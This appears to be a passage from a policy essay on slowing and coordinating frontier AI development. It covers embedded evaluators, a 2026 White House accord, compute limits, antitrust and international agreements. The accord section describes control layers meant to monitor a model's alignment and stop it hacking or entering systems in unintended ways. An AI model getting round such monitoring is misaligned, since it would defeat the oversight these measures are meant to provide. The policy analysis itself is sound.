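Amodei wants the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Some commitments are easy to check from the inside. For example, an evaluator at Anthropic could confirm that the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research. Establishing that a model is safe would be much harder, because there is no agreed test for safety. Evaluators also can't see projects in companies or countries that haven't let them in.

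Their reports could still change a rival's decision. In the two-company example with *p* at 0.3, a company should test only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts 50% sure, and evaluators then report that the rival is testing. If evaluators wrongly report 20% of rushing companies as testing, the company's confidence rises to 83%, and it should test. If they wrongly report 40%, its confidence rises only to 71%, and it should still rush.

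Reports can build trust in this way only if rivals can see and believe them. A company has good reason to protect the technical details, but rivals need only the conclusion, from an evaluator the company can't fire for reaching an unwelcome one. Karpf's fear that companies will capture their evaluators therefore matters as much for rivals as for the public.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

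| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and stop it hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| An internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these and see that the company fixes problems |

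The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties now. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up his terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

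The accord could make careless mistakes less common, because more people would check each company's work. It does much less to reduce rivalry, because none of its four layers limits how fast a company may go, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so competitors have little new reason to trust the company.

The accord also leaves open who is fit to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though she runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published before the accord, proposes that the government examine developers itself, accredit private verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk. A verifier that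 depends on the government for its assignments has less reason to please the company it examines.

### Proposals for laws

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The assessments, audits and evaluators would expose recklessness. The speed limits would go further and forbid something each company has a strong incentive to do. Unlike the accord, such a law would bind companies that never agreed to it, at least within the United States.

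Other proposals concentrate on information. ARI would have developers tell the government every quarter how far they have automated their research. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to require openness about the risks of such automation, protect whistleblowers and give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. OpenAI argues that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments with a good understanding of the technology must do so. This would address the unilateralist's curse directly by moving the decision to a larger group, although officials can also all make the same mistake. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

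### Measuring the speed of AI

To enforce a limit on the speed of AI development, regulators need a way to measure it. The amount of computing used to train a model is a natural choice, because large training runs need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. Belfield would tie domestic rules to this measure. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty against superintelligence also limits training by the number of operations.

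A model's training computation is a poor guide to what it can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Developers could therefore keep building more capable models under a fixed limit on training computation.

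Limits on computing would still slow AI progress. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, including the search for better algorithms. Regulators could also limit capabilities directly, but capabilities are harder to measure than computing. METR had seen Anthropic's private figures and still could not be sure whether the company had passed its own threshold for faster AI progress. A company close to a legal limit would also have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement.

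### Antitrust law and the stock market

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements make customers pay more for less. An agreement to slow AI might have the same effect, even if its purpose is safety. On 18 September, six days after the endorsements of Amodei's plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors.

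Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense because they apply to different measures. Companies can usually publish a safety method or hire evaluators without consulting anyone, but agreeing to limit their speed is much closer to what a cartel does. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

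The caution is reasonable, since a waiver that let the leading companies agree on pace could also help them keep out smaller rivals. A law that set the pace would avoid most of this problem because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a pact, but a government would have to be willing to pass it.

The stock market makes governments less willing to agree to slow AI development. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American market's value depends on expectations about AI, so a serious slowdown could hurt many people who have never used it. Publicly traded companies may also feel pressure to keep growing. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence of this pressure than it might seem, because its planned structure gives public shareholders almost no control and its shares rose after it announced a six-week delay. Investors might react very differently to a year-long delay.

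### Developers outside the agreement

Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers of open-weight models did not sign the White House Accord. How much this matters depends on why people take risks.

If well-meaning developers merely disagree, an incomplete agreement still helps a lot. Suppose six developers each judge a harmful action (*V* = −1) independently. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that someone goes ahead is about 65%. If five accept a majority vote and the sixth ignores it, the chance falls to about 18%, compared with 3% for a group of five developers who all accept the vote.

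When actors are rivals, one outsider can undo an agreement among the rest. Members may keep their promises at first, but once the outsider threatens to overtake them, each must either break the pact or lose. Penalizing members doesn't help, because it only slows them down. The pact then lasts only as long as the members' lead, unless they can slow the outsider too. This is why Amodei combines his plan with controls on chip exports to China, and why MIRI's draft treaty also addresses non-signatories. According to MIRI, the draft doesn't require signatories to enforce its ban against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. Depending on what counts as reasonable, that could bring back the danger of threats and sabotage.

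### What governments have agreed

Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China alone. After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including its biological, nuclear and cyber risks (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). In connection with Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage more cooperation, which Amodei welcomed.

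A hotline could make misunderstandings less dangerous, though it doesn't slow either country. In the example of secret bids for dominance, suppose a rival's prompt explanations cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%. About 70% of the remaining alarms would then be real, compared with a third before. This works only if each side believes what the other tells it.

There are some signs that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If the leaders of both countries believed this, their situation would be closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and verification would matter more than punishment. But publishing an essay is far easier than delaying training, and neither government has agreed to any limit on how fast its companies may develop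 AI.

Public campaigners want much more. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement could go as far as banning superintelligence. The first of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft treaty forbids signatories to develop it or let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. This ban would deal with both rivalry and over-optimism if every capable state joined, but those states would have to give up the benefits they expect from the technology.

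Britain is asking for less. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover the two countries that matter most. But the group decides by consensus, so any member can veto the compact, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Members may agree most easily on disclosure, which would at least make it easier to see who is taking risks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may ask other countries to accept the principles before it has made them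 binding at home.
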